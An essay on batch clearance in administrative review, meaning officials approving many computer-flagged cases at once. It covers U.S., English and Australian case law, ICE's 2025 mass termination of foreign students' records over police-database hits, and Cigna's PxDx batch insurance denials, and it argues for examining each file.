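# Batch clearance in administrative review and the case for examining each file

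## What batch clearance is, and what examining a case requires

Batch clearance means deciding many administrative cases by one act of approval, refusal or termination, without examining each case. Government agencies do this, and so do private bodies that decide many claims, such as health insurers. It is most tempting where a computer proposes decisions faster than officials can read the files. The opposite practice is individual examination, in which someone with the file, the time and the power to decide differently considers one person's facts.

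A housing office, for example, pays a rent allowance to tenants below an income limit. Overnight, a program compares the tenants' applications with tax records and puts a flag (a mark that a record may need action) on 1,000 of them. In the morning an official opens a list of the flagged cases, each with a name, a case number and the word "refuse". She scrolls through it for twenty minutes and clicks "approve all", and 1,000 refusal letters go out. Suppose that 30 of the flags are false because the program matched a son to the tax record of a father with the same name, or counted a single redundancy payment as a monthly wage. The application files would show these mistakes, but the official sees only the list, where those 30 rows look like the other 970.

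Her click is the sign-off, the act by which an official makes a proposed decision final. It is batch clearance because a single act covers every case and neither she nor anyone before her has looked at each tenant's facts. If ten caseworkers had each read a hundred files and the official had then signed their combined list, there would still be one signature, but the office would have examined every case.

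### Neighbouring practices

Batch processing means running many records through a computer at once. The overnight comparison was batch processing, and it left open how the office would decide each case afterwards.

In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Martina Conticelli, an administrative lawyer in Rome, compares how different legal systems would treat two invented applicants. The first, a restaurant owner, applies for a pandemic bonus on a fully automated government platform, with no official involved. The platform displays a page stating that she is ineligible. She gets no hearing and no reasons, and she cannot correct her form. The second applicant wants a licence for a newspaper kiosk. An AI program gives an opinion on the application, and the local authority decides. Batch clearance has features of both cases. It formally resembles the kiosk case because a human official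 acts, but if that official approves 300 of the program's opinions at once without opening a file, each applicant is in much the same position as the restaurant owner. Lawyers therefore argue about whether such a click makes the outcome a solely automated decision, meaning one in which no human takes a meaningful part.

A general rule can affect many people without anyone examining their individual cases. If the legislature lowers the income limit for an allowance, 1,000 tenants may lose it, but nobody has yet made a finding about a particular tenant. General permits are similar. When an agency allows everyone to run a market stall below a certain size, there is no application to examine.

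Checking a sample is harder to distinguish from batch clearance, because the official reads some files with care. Suppose the official in the housing office draws 50 of the 1,000 files at random. With 30 false flags on the list, she has roughly a four in five chance of finding at least one, and on average she will find one or two. She learns something useful about the program's accuracy this way. But if she corrects the errors she found and approves the rest, she is still batch-clearing the 950 cases she hasn't read, and about 28 tenants will lose their allowance by mistake.

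Finally, a group decision is one reasoned decision on an issue that many cases share, made openly for the whole group. If 200 of the tenants draw the same kind of pension and the law leaves it unclear whether that pension counts as income, the office can invite arguments, settle the point once and publish its reasons. It must still check whether each tenant draws that pension. Group decisions are one possible remedy for overloaded agencies, and they differ from batch clearance because someone has considered the question being decided.

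### Four points at which cases can be bundled

An agency can treat cases together at any of four points:

- **Selection.** One query picks out the 1,000 tenants.
- **Finding of fact.** The office accepts for all of them that the tax record is right about their income.
- **Sign-off.** One click makes all the refusals final.
- **Notice of reasons.** Every tenant gets the same sentence about exceeding the limit.

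An office that bundles cases at one point need not bundle them at the others. It can select 1,000 people with a single query and then give each file to a caseworker. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court Justice Lord Sales (2025) suggests an arrangement of this kind for discretionary powers, with software as a triage system that raises "red flags" for a human to consider in more detail. An office can also send identical letters after reading every file carefully, if the reason really is the same each time.

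Conversely, an official might click 1,000 times, once per row, and never open a file. Strictly, this is not batch clearance, since there are 1,000 acts, but the tenants are no better off, and a law that required only a separate signature for each case would not prevent it. Separate reasons are also little proof that the official examined each file, now that software can write them. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, asks what a statement of reasons is worth when a language model composed it and the responsible official merely passed it on.

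So the finding of fact carries most of the weight. The older case law, which predates all of this technology, points the same way.

### What courts have required

*Londoner v. Denver*, a 1908 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the cost of paving a street. Denver's charter handled the lots in a paving district together at nearly every step. A board of public works divided the cost among the lots, the city clerk announced the shares in a newspaper advertisement, and the city council fixed all the charges in one ordinance. Between the advertisement and the ordinance, however, owners had thirty days to object in writing, and the council had to hear and decide their objections.

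A group of owners filed eleven objections in January 1900. The council then met in a special session without telling them, heard nobody, and passed a resolution confirming every share of the cost. The council stated in the resolution that no one had complained about how the board had divided the cost, and that the owners had only denied the city's right to charge anybody. But the owners' third objection was that the charges on individual lots exceeded the benefit to those lots. The council would have had trouble adopting that resolution if it had gone through the objections with the owners present.

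The Court held the assessment void because the owners had not had a hearing before the ordinance was passed. Due process required more than the chance to file a written complaint, at least where Colorado law kept the same complaint out of the courts. The owners had a right to support their case "by argument however brief" and, if need be, by proof "however informal". The Court found no constitutional fault in the charter, which provided for a single ordinance covering the whole district.

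In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided seven years after *Londoner*, a landowner challenged a state order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent without giving any owner a hearing. Justice Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote the opinion upholding the order. He granted that it might be unjust to an owner whose property was already valued in full, but said such an owner had had an earlier opportunity to protest and appeal. The other owners were all in the same position. Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in it, and their protection lies in their political power over those who make it. He added that government could not go on without some "limit to individual argument".

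Holmes distinguished the paving case on the ground that a relatively small number of people were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds". The housing office case involves 1,000 tenants, but each refusal depends on that tenant's own income. An agency could therefore argue that too many people are affected for the distinction to apply, while the tenants could point to the individual grounds. The tenants have the better reading, because Holmes contrasted the paving case with a determination "dealing only with the principle" behind all the assessments in a county, and no general principle can establish whether a program has confused a son with his father. But the opinion does not settle the point, and its remark about government having to go on is the strongest support it offers for batch clearance.

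Unlike the two Denver cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) dealt with an official who signs what others have prepared. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum rates that agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary listened to the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order, which recited his "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

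The government argued that Congress had given the power to the department as a whole, so one official could examine the evidence and another could decide. The Court rejected this argument: "The one who decides must hear." Hearing did not have to be literal, since argument could be in writing and competent subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence. The Secretary could even have assigned the whole matter to an assistant, if the assistant had also made the findings and the order. The alleged defect was that the Secretary had made the decision without hearing the case, which was heard by an official who took no responsibility for the decision. The recital of careful consideration did not settle the matter, because officials could then defeat the statute "by mere assertion".

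*Morgan* does not govern every routine form, because the statute in question demanded a "full hearing" and the Court distinguished the Secretary's duty from ordinary executive action. The 1936 ruling also decided only that the government had to answer the allegations. Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court held the order itself void for lack of the full hearing, in *Morgan v. United States* (1938).

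Australian judges have gone further in limiting what an official may leave to others. In *Tickner v Chapman*, which Pasquale quotes, a minister had to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, and he relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel held that a "mere summary" could not suffice, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations. An official who sees only a row marked "refuse" has much less information than a summary would provide.

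English law addresses the question differently, through the rule against fettering discretion, under which an official to whom Parliament has given a choice must not bind himself in advance so tightly that he stops choosing. The leading case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A gas company had spent over £4 million on cylinders at about £20 each and wanted investment grants for them, but the ministry refused grants for any item costing less than £25. Lord Reid saw nothing wrong with this. An authority that has dealt with "a multitude of similar applications" will naturally develop a policy precise enough to be called a rule. It may apply that rule so long as it remains willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say", though it need not offer an oral hearing.

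In *British Oxygen*, Viscount Dilhorne thought it "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" to consider applications that the policy was bound to reject, though people could still argue for a change of policy. This is a serious argument for clearing cases in bulk, and it works where the facts are beyond dispute, as the cost of a cylinder was in that case. The housing office's income limit is equally fixed, but the program may have got the tenants' incomes wrong, so an application that looks certain to fail may still qualify.

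### Time per case

Courts can require an official to consider the file, but they have trouble telling whether he did. The law professor Adam Samaha, whose work on rubber stamps Pasquale discusses, defends some rubber-stamping as a way to get decent decisions at tolerable cost, or as an adaptation to overload. He also considered "thoughtfulness audits" of decision-makers but had reservations, because rubber stamps are hard to define and verify, and even random audits cost money.

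Time per case is a cruder measure, but it is often available. It is the time available for sign-off divided by the number of cases signed off. In the housing office, twenty minutes for 1,000 refusals gives 1.2 seconds per case. This is an upper limit on the average attention each case received at that step, because the official may have spent part of the twenty minutes on the telephone. The average also doesn't show how she divided her attention, since she could have spent two minutes on each of ten tenants and no time on the other 990.

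A quick decision is not necessarily a bad one, because an easy case needs little time. Pasquale's examples are a driver caught on camera running a red light and an online application for a fishing licence. He thinks an automated answer is legitimate in such cases as long as a person is within reach for an appeal. Staff may also have examined the file before it reached the official, as *Morgan* allows. If caseworkers spent six minutes on each of the 1,000 files, that is 100 hours of examination, and the official's 1.2 seconds per file matter much less. It would then matter whether the caseworkers could change the outcome or only pass it along.

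Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI service to cut the time it takes to rule on an unemployment benefit appeal from three hours to five minutes. The software drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the documents, and a human referee reviews each one. A referee may be able to check a date in five minutes, but cannot read a long transcript and decide which witness to believe in that time.

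If the time spent per case is too short for anyone to have opened the file, the case was not individually examined at that step. This is why the 15 minutes in the American student-records episode of 2025 matter. A longer time proves very little, since an official with an hour per case may still sign whatever decision is proposed on the screen. Sales would also ask that the official have the authority and competence to change the decision and have considered all the relevant data.

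### What examination yields beyond the single decision

Reading the tenant's file may let her keep her allowance, and it can also help people whose files nobody has reached yet. An official who finds that several of the first hundred flags come from mixed-up names can stop processing the list. Similarly, under the Nevada plan, a referee who disagrees with the software revises the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy. This depends on referees disagreeing when they should. If they approve everything in the time allowed, the department has no discrepancies to investigate and cannot tell whether the software is accurate or the referees are not reading its documents.

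Examining a case also produces reasons that an appeal court can review. British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, as Sales notes, though a statute or fairness may require them, and judges distrust new reasons that an official gives only after a challenge. After a batch approval, those may be the only reasons available, because no one considered this tenant's case at the time. An appeal may also fail to correct the mistake. Experts warned about the Nevada plan that a reviewing court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a wrong finding of fact could survive because a human had formally approved it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1936 that the law gives weight to an official's findings on the assumption that he considered the evidence. If he approved the program's findings without considering the evidence, a court that defers to him is in effect deferring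 to the program.

Examining files also shows where a system errs. Sales points out that well-built software can leave a good audit trail, and warns that a mistake in an algorithm can spread quickly and widely. But a log of 1,000 approvals out of 1,000 shows only that the official clicked. To learn the error rate, someone has to establish the right answer in at least some of the files. Reading files one at a time is also poor at catching some errors, such as bias against a group, which may show only as a pattern across many decisions that each look reasonable alone. To find where the system errs, a random sample of 50 files, together with statistics on the whole list, might work as well as reading all 1,000, and take perhaps a twentieth of the reading time. The case for examining every file therefore has to rest mainly on the corrections and the reasons, which a sample gives only to the people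 whose files are in it.

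## Student records ended by list in the United States, 2025

In the spring of 2025, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ended the official records of several thousand foreign students, working from lists of people whose names had turned up in a police database. The episode is well documented because one student sued, and the judge made the government hand over its emails and questioned a senior official about them in open court.

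A foreign student in the United States has both a visa and a status. She uses the visa to enter the country. Her status, F-1 for most academic students, allows her to stay while she studies or does approved practical training afterwards, even if her visa expires. ICE and the universities track status in a shared database, the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), where each record is either active or terminated.

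Before 2025, ICE rarely terminated student records on its own initiative. It did so in emergencies, such as when a school called about a student who was threatening to kill a teacher. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a 2026 ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed the 2025 terminations, a government witness estimated that ICE made about six such terminations in 2024 and about 5,500 from January to early May 2025.

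### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

Most of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). The hearing, on 29 April 2025, was in *Patel v. Lyons*, a suit by a student, Akshar Patel, against ICE's acting director. Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, the ICE assistant director whose staff had done much of the work. He said that his staff had named the effort the Student Criminal Alien Initiative, that it was centred at the department's headquarters, and that it was not in writing. The initiative began in mid-March, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*.

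Staff ran the names of just under 1.3 million foreign students in batches through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a national police database. Ten to twenty federal employees, with help from contractors, spent two to three weeks on this. Up to this point the work was batch processing and had not affected any student. The search produced over 16,000 hits. Staff then checked whether the person in each police record was the student, since different people can share a name. The number fell to 13,900 and then to just over 6,400, or about one in 200 of the students searched.

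Watson did not break the reduction down. AIP attributes it to the removal of false matches, and if that is right, about six in ten of the first hits concerned the wrong person. (American election officials run into the same difficulty when they match voter rolls against other databases.)

Watson's staff put the remaining names on spreadsheets, one for each day's work, and sent them to the State Department, which issues visas. Watson did not know what officials there did with the names, beyond conducting "their own analysis". The department returned the spreadsheets roughly weekly for at least three weeks, with every name still on them. Over 3,000 of the students had held valid visas, which the State Department revoked. The others' visas had already expired. Watson's division then passed the lists to the office that runs SEVIS and told it to terminate the records.

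It is hard to tell whether this process spared any students, and AIP still considered the question open in March 2026. There were some 900 fewer terminations (5,500) than referrals (6,400), but the terminations figure is a witness's rough estimate, so the gap is weak evidence that anyone read a file and decided to spare the student.

### One list of 735 names

Patel's name was on one of the spreadsheets, so the court obtained the emails about it. On Tuesday 1 April at 4:58 pm, Watson sent the State Department 735 names for review and "any action deemed appropriate".

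State Department officials replied on 2 April at 3:35 pm. They had compared the names with their own systems and sorted the students into two tabs. The first listed students with valid visas, and the officials asked how ICE wanted them to prioritise the revocations. The second listed students without valid visas, including Patel. Because these students had no visas to revoke, the officials asked the Department of Homeland Security to terminate their records in SEVIS.

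At 3:50 pm a division chief who worked under Watson answered, "Please terminate everyone in SEVIS." The State Department had asked for termination only for the people on the second tab, but this instruction also covered those on the first.

The order came fifteen minutes after the State Department's email, which left about 1.2 seconds for each of the 735 names. Nobody can open 735 records in that time, so nobody examined them individually at the sign-off. This calculation assumes that the list that came back was the one that went out. Judge Reyes inferred that it was because Patel was on both, and Watson replied only "I believe so". But the conclusion would be much the same if only 50 names had come back, since the division chief would still have had at most 18 seconds for each.

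The State Department had longer, from 4:58 pm to 3:35 pm the next day. Those 22 hours and 37 minutes allowed about 111 seconds per name for one person working through the night, and several people may have shared the work. However, the email describes only a comparison with visa records, which would show whether a student had a valid visa but not whether he had done anything to lose his status.

The 1.2 seconds also don't rule out that subordinates had examined the cases earlier, as *Morgan* allows, and Watson's staff had much more time than the division chief. Ten to twenty people working eight hours a day for two to three weeks would work 800 to 2,400 hours, or three to nine minutes for each of the 16,000 hits, not counting the contractors. That estimate is high because the database run took up some of those weeks. Still, three minutes is enough to read one line of a criminal record and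 see how the case ended. Somebody may well have read every row, so what the rows contained and what ICE did with them are better evidence than the time spent.

### Why a hit was not a ground for termination

Watson agreed with Judge Reyes that the National Crime Information Center database includes missing persons, people ticketed for reckless driving, and people who were arrested but never tried or convicted. When she said that terminating students merely because their names appeared there would be inappropriate, he replied, "That's fair," and added that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case.

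Federal regulations allow few ways of losing F-1 status, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out in *Bushireddy*. A criminal record counts as a failure to maintain status only if it contains a conviction, the conviction is for a crime of violence, and the crime carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Unauthorised work and false information given to the department also count. Otherwise the department can end a student's status in three situations:

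- It revokes a waiver that had allowed the student to enter.
- A member of Congress introduces a private bill to give the student permanent residence.
- It publishes a notice citing national security, diplomatic or public safety reasons.

An arrest is not enough under any of these provisions.

Patel's record fell far short of the standard. Police had arrested him for reckless driving in November 2018, and the charge was dismissed three months later, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* of April 2025 that first protected him. The printout in ICE's files included the words "case dismissed". Patel told the court that he had disclosed the matter to government agencies at least twice when applying to keep his status, and they had let him stay.

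Mansi Reddy Bushireddy is an Indian national with a master's degree in computer science from the University of Texas at Arlington. Police arrested her for shoplifting in April 2023, and the misdemeanour charge was dismissed that August after she completed an awareness course and community service. ICE terminated her student record on 4 April 2025. Her university told her the next day, and she had no earlier warning and no chance to respond. The stated reason was that she was "otherwise failing to maintain status" because a criminal records check had identified her "and/or" the government had revoked her visa. The notice did not specify the criminal record, so she had to guess that it was the shoplifting charge.

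The program correctly flagged Patel and Bushireddy, because it was looking for students with an entry in the police database and both had one. After the terminations, the government checked whether it had matched the right people. Its lawyer, Johnny Walker, told Judge Reyes that it had found and corrected 23 false matches. If the check covered all 6,400 referrals, ICE had identified the right person more than 99.6 per cent of the time. But the check tested only identity. It did not examine whether the law allowed ICE to end the record of a student with a dismissed charge, which was the question that decided Patel's and Bushireddy's cases.

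A student could lose a job over a mistake that was later corrected. The Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed by an association of nearly 600 colleges and its co-plaintiffs, describes a graduate in financial mathematics who says he has never had contact with the police. He learned on 3 April that ICE had terminated his record, and he had to leave his job at a financial services firm. ICE reactivated the record on 27 April. By then the firm had filled his position, and under the terms of his status he had until 29 July to find another job or leave the country. These are allegations, and the complaint does not explain how his name got on a list.

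### The government's replies

Watson's main answer was that his staff had examined the cases. He told Judge Reyes that they had sorted the hits by charge and outcome, and that "each record was scrutinized based on the criminal history". This may be accurate, but it is hard to reconcile with the results. Bushireddy's row on ICE's spreadsheet cited the section of the Texas Penal Code for her misdemeanour and had the word "DISMISSED" in capitals. Anyone who compared that row with the regulation would have seen no ground for termination.

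*Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned another Indian graduate, Manoj Mashatti, whom police had arrested for drunk driving in 2022. Watson stated in a declaration that the outcome of the charge was "unknown" when ICE matched Mashatti to his criminal record. Mashatti had completed a deferred adjudication, and no court convicted him. So in at least one case, ICE went ahead without the information its staff were supposed to use for sorting.

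Sorting cases into categories counts as examination only if the category can change the outcome. Watson gave no example of a student his staff dropped from the list because a court had dismissed the charge. If a dismissed charge and an assault conviction both led to the same spreadsheet and the same order, the staff read the files but had no power to decide them differently. Individual examination requires both the reading and that power.

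The government also replied that a termination in SEVIS did not decide anything. Watson called it "a red flag" for checking whether a student was still complying with the terms of the visa. Walker described it as an investigative flag for the university or another agency to follow up. Walker said Patel had been lawfully present throughout and was not subject to immediate detention or removal.

The SEVIS entry that ICE chose stated that the student was failing to maintain status, and the department's own website told students in that position to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. If the entry had only been a flag, that would have been a good answer, because someone could have examined each case afterwards, much as in the triage arrangement that Lord Sales suggests. Judge Reyes pointed out that ICE could have written to the universities and asked them to look into these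 students without terminating anyone. Walker conceded that the entry was "not necessarily the right" option to select. His best guess, which he said was not based on first-hand information, was that someone had picked a catch-all from a drop-down menu because it had a text field for the police hit. He did not know whether an employee or a contractor had done it.

Walker also accepted that some schools had kept students out of class, though he said a call to an ICE field office could clear this up. That leaves the checking to a university official, who sees an entry reporting a violation and has to suspect that the government doesn't mean it. Judge Sooknanan, who decided *Bushireddy*, found it implausible that terminations had no effect on status and asked why ICE had carried out thousands of them if that were true.

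Lawsuits offset some of what the government saved by acting quickly. One of Patel's lawyers represented about 125 affected students, none of whom had received advance notice. Judge Reyes observed that if ICE had written to Patel first, he or his lawyers would have replied that he was in status, and the matter would have ended there. Instead, by the date of the hearing, there were about 60 lawsuits around the country, some with many plaintiffs.

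### The rulings on the student records

The first rulings were emergency orders. On 16 April 2025, Judge Reyes told ICE to restore Patel's record as soon as possible, and other courts issued similar orders for other students. ICE then restored every record it had terminated under the initiative and, on 26 April, issued a new policy on terminations.

This made further emergency relief harder to get. On 5 May, Judge Carl Nichols refused preliminary injunctions in three cases because students who could again work and attend class no longer faced irreparable harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ozturk v. Noem*. Chen's (2025) case summary for the same database, *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, reports that on 14 May the court refused Bushireddy an injunction even though it thought the termination had probably been unlawful.

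The government then argued that the lawsuits were moot. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Mashatti* that courts had almost unanimously disagreed. The new policy did not address whether an arrest could lead to termination, so nothing prevented ICE from terminating records the same way again. The old terminations also remained visible in each record's history.

The courts could therefore decide whether the terminations had been lawful, and in 2026 several did. Judge Reyes ruled for Patel on 27 February. As of 22 July, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Patel v. Lyons* showed no appeal, and the parties were dealing with his lawyers' fees. Judge Sooknanan ruled for Bushireddy on 18 March, and Judge Richard Leon ruled for Mashatti on 9 July. Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026) reported in June that a federal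 court in South Dakota had also ruled for a postdoctoral fellow whose drunk-driving charge had been dismissed. The government had appealed earlier in that case but dropped the appeal in October 2025, according to the Clearinghouse's *Saxena v. Noem*.

In his *Motion for Summary Judgment*, Patel objected that ICE had acted with "no notice, no legal basis, and no individualized determination". The later rulings rest on the second objection, so they are narrower than judgments against batch clearance. Judge Sooknanan held that the termination of Bushireddy's record was arbitrary and capricious because a dismissed misdemeanour is not a failure to maintain status. She considered Bushireddy's case identical to Patel's in all relevant respects, and cited the *Patel* opinion in support of leaving the constitutional due process claim undecided. Judge Leon also set the constitutional claim aside, and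 found Mashatti's termination unlawful "for the simple reason that it was unsupported by federal regulation". The South Dakota court ruled against the termination because the government could not identify any regulation that authorised it.

These students would therefore have won even if a caseworker had spent an hour on each file and then terminated the record over the same dismissed charge. The rulings leave open what would happen if ICE used a list to terminate the records of students who had all been convicted of serious violent crimes. The legal standard has some bearing on that case, because it requires an agency to "examine the relevant data" and explain how the facts led to its choice. In *Bushireddy*, the whole administrative record was a handful of emails and several pages of a redacted spreadsheet, and an agency that clears cases in batches will often have little more than this.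 But a good explanation that applied to everyone on the list might satisfy the standard even if nobody had read each file.

There is also a reasonable argument that the initiative needed legal review more than individual examination. ICE made the same basic mistake about student after student, treating an entry in the police database as a failure to maintain status. A lawyer who compared that premise with the regulation in March could have stopped the initiative without opening a file. Someone would still have had to read the files of students with convictions to see whether the crime was violent and how long a sentence it carried. Reading files would probably have exposed the general mistake too, since a few rows like Bushireddy's are enough to cast doubt on ICE's premise. Neither the emails nor Watson's testimony shows that anyone was required to compare a row with the regulation at any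 stage.

### The revoked visas

When ICE restored the SEVIS records, the State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked. As Judge Sooknanan explained, this left students with valid status but no visa. They could go on studying, but if they went home to visit a sick relative, they would need a new visa from the State Department to come back. Courts generally treat the revocation of an individual visa as unreviewable, so most of the lawsuits did not challenge it.

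In their suit in Boston against both departments, the Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration and its co-plaintiffs allege that the government cancelled visas "en masse without warning or individualized review". The lack of individual examination is a central part of their claim. On 20 March 2026, Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss most of the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). She relied on Supreme Court decisions under which a bar on reviewing individual decisions does not extend to a general practice or policy. She wrote that the colleges were contesting "a group of decisions" that followed from a broad policy of acting on hits in the police database, not any particular revocation.

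On this reasoning, the State Department lost some of its protection from court review by deciding the cases in bulk. If its officials had considered 3,000 visas separately and revoked each for its own reasons, a court might have been unable to review any of them. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security called the ruling an attempt to "kneecap" the President's constitutional powers and said that studying in the United States is a privilege, not a right. Judge Saris decided only that the case could proceed, not whether the State Department must consider each student before it revokes a visa.

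## Insurance denials signed in batches by Cigna's doctors

In March 2023, two years before ICE terminated the student records, journalists reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused. The figure for ICE's list of 735 names happens to be the same. The doctors signed the refusals in batches, denying payment for tests and treatments that patients had already had.

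Cigna is a private company, so the constitutional right to a hearing recognized in *Londoner* does not bind it, but state law can give an insurer's doctors a duty much like an official's. In California, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may refuse care as not medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quoted this rule in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the main ruling so far in a lawsuit over Cigna's refusals. In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients who sued also rely on a state regulation that requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" investigation of each claim. They also say that Cigna's own policies promise a decision "by a Medical Director", a doctor the company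 employs to review claims.

As in *Morgan*, the rules assign the decision to a particular person, and the dispute is about whether that person made it. Unlike the Secretary of Agriculture, an insurer that pays claims out of its own funds also has a financial motive to refuse them, because it keeps the money from every claim it refuses.

### How PxDx works

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Most of what the public knows about it comes from ProPublica, which investigated it with another news organisation, The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, developed the system with his team. It has four steps:

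1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it accepts each one.
2. When a claim arrives for a procedure on the list, a program compares the patient's diagnosis with the accepted illnesses. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically.
3. If they do not match, the program flags the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs a batch of refusals electronically, and each patient gets a letter.

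Before PxDx, a nurse would screen a claim and a medical director would review it before Cigna refused it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica that this process could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal. The procedures on the list typically cost a few hundred dollars too, so paying the bill without reviewing it was often cheaper.

PxDx therefore often replaced automatic payment rather than individual examination. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to an internal presentation, it was paying every claim for the test "without review". Its officials estimated that Cigna would use PxDx to refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. They added the test even though they expected "a negative customer experience".

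### 300,000 refusals in two months

ProPublica's count comes partly from a spreadsheet that listed Cigna's medical directors and the number of PxDx cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these cases were refusals. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx. One doctor refused 121,000 in January and February. Another refused more than 80,000 in the same period, and a third refused more than 63,000.

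ProPublica attributes the average of 1.2 seconds to Cigna's documents but does not show the calculation. If it is the doctors' time on PxDx divided by the number of refusals, they spent about 100 hours on 300,000 claims. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." which is a fifth of a second each, six times faster than the average. Nobody could open a patient's file at either speed. The patients' complaint and Judge Drozd's order also give the 1.2-second figure, but the patients took it from ProPublica and the judge took it from the patients, so neither independently confirms it.

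Muney's account suggests that no one else had examined the claims earlier. He told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. He was probably right about the hiring, since at five minutes per claim, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

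The reporting does not show how many claims PxDx approved over the same period or how many of the denials were wrong.

### Appeals and a vitamin D test

Muney and other former executives stressed that patients and their doctors can appeal. But Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without anyone at Cigna having read the file.

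Appeals against insurers in general are rarer still. Rogin, reporting for PBS News Hour, cited federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of more than 49 million denials in 2021. The patients suing Cigna use a similar figure in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* and allege that Cigna knew appeals would be this rare. That figure covers the wider market, though, and Cigna's own estimate of the appeal rate for PxDx was 25 times higher.

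A low appeal rate is weak evidence that the denials were accurate. Some patients may accept that the denial was correct, while others may decide that a bill of a few hundred dollars is not worth months of dispute. ProPublica did not report an overall reversal rate for PxDx, but it followed one case to the end.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he probably could not have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

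The program may well have compared the codes correctly in this case, but as with Akshar Patel's entry in the police database, an accurate flag may not justify the decision. Examining a file individually does not guarantee a correct decision either. On the first appeal, the second Cigna doctor gave a reason that referred to van Terheyden's own records, and the result was still wrong.

### Cigna's defence

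Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It has also publicly described PxDx as a simple sorting tool, not artificial intelligence. It also said the review happens after the patient has received the service, so a refusal affects who pays and does not deny anyone care.

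Cigna defended PxDx more fully in its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the patients had misunderstood the system (Cigna, 2024). It said that a health plan's administrator has to make sure the plan pays only for what it covers, that PxDx is one way of checking this, and that members whose claims fail the check get a letter explaining why. Cigna also relied on Muney's explanation that PxDx cheaply identified claims the company "had a right to deny", and on his statement that he had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. It argued that none of the patients had identified a term in their plan that entitled them to payment or prohibited a process like PxDx.

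Cigna has the stronger argument that PxDx is not artificial intelligence, since a program that looks up codes on a fixed list does not learn or predict anything. In its later answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was even an "algorithm", which is harder to accept in the ordinary sense of the word. Neither label matters much, because a patient whose doctor had a good reason for an unusual test is no better off if the program that flagged it was simple.

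The point about care is fair, and a $350 bill is a much smaller harm than losing the right to stay in a country. But patients who had to pay for one test themselves may hesitate to get the next. PxDx can plausibly get a matching claim paid faster, but it cannot have sped up payment for the nerve test much, because Cigna was already paying all those claims without review.

Cigna's defence is weakest on the question of who decides claims. Cigna told the court that PxDx allows its doctors to review claims and approve or deny them. But Muney, whose account of the system's purpose Cigna cited with approval, said in the same article that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna's motion also describes PxDx mainly as a check on coverage, but the company admits in its answer that it has also used PxDx to decide whether certain services are medically necessary, a judgment that California law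 reserves for licensed professionals.

### Does a list this simple need a doctor?

A clerk could check whether a diagnosis is on a list, and a computer can do it faster. If the decision required nothing more, paying a doctor to sign it would be a waste of money. *British Oxygen* would also support a fixed rule here, as long as the company listened to patients with something new to say.

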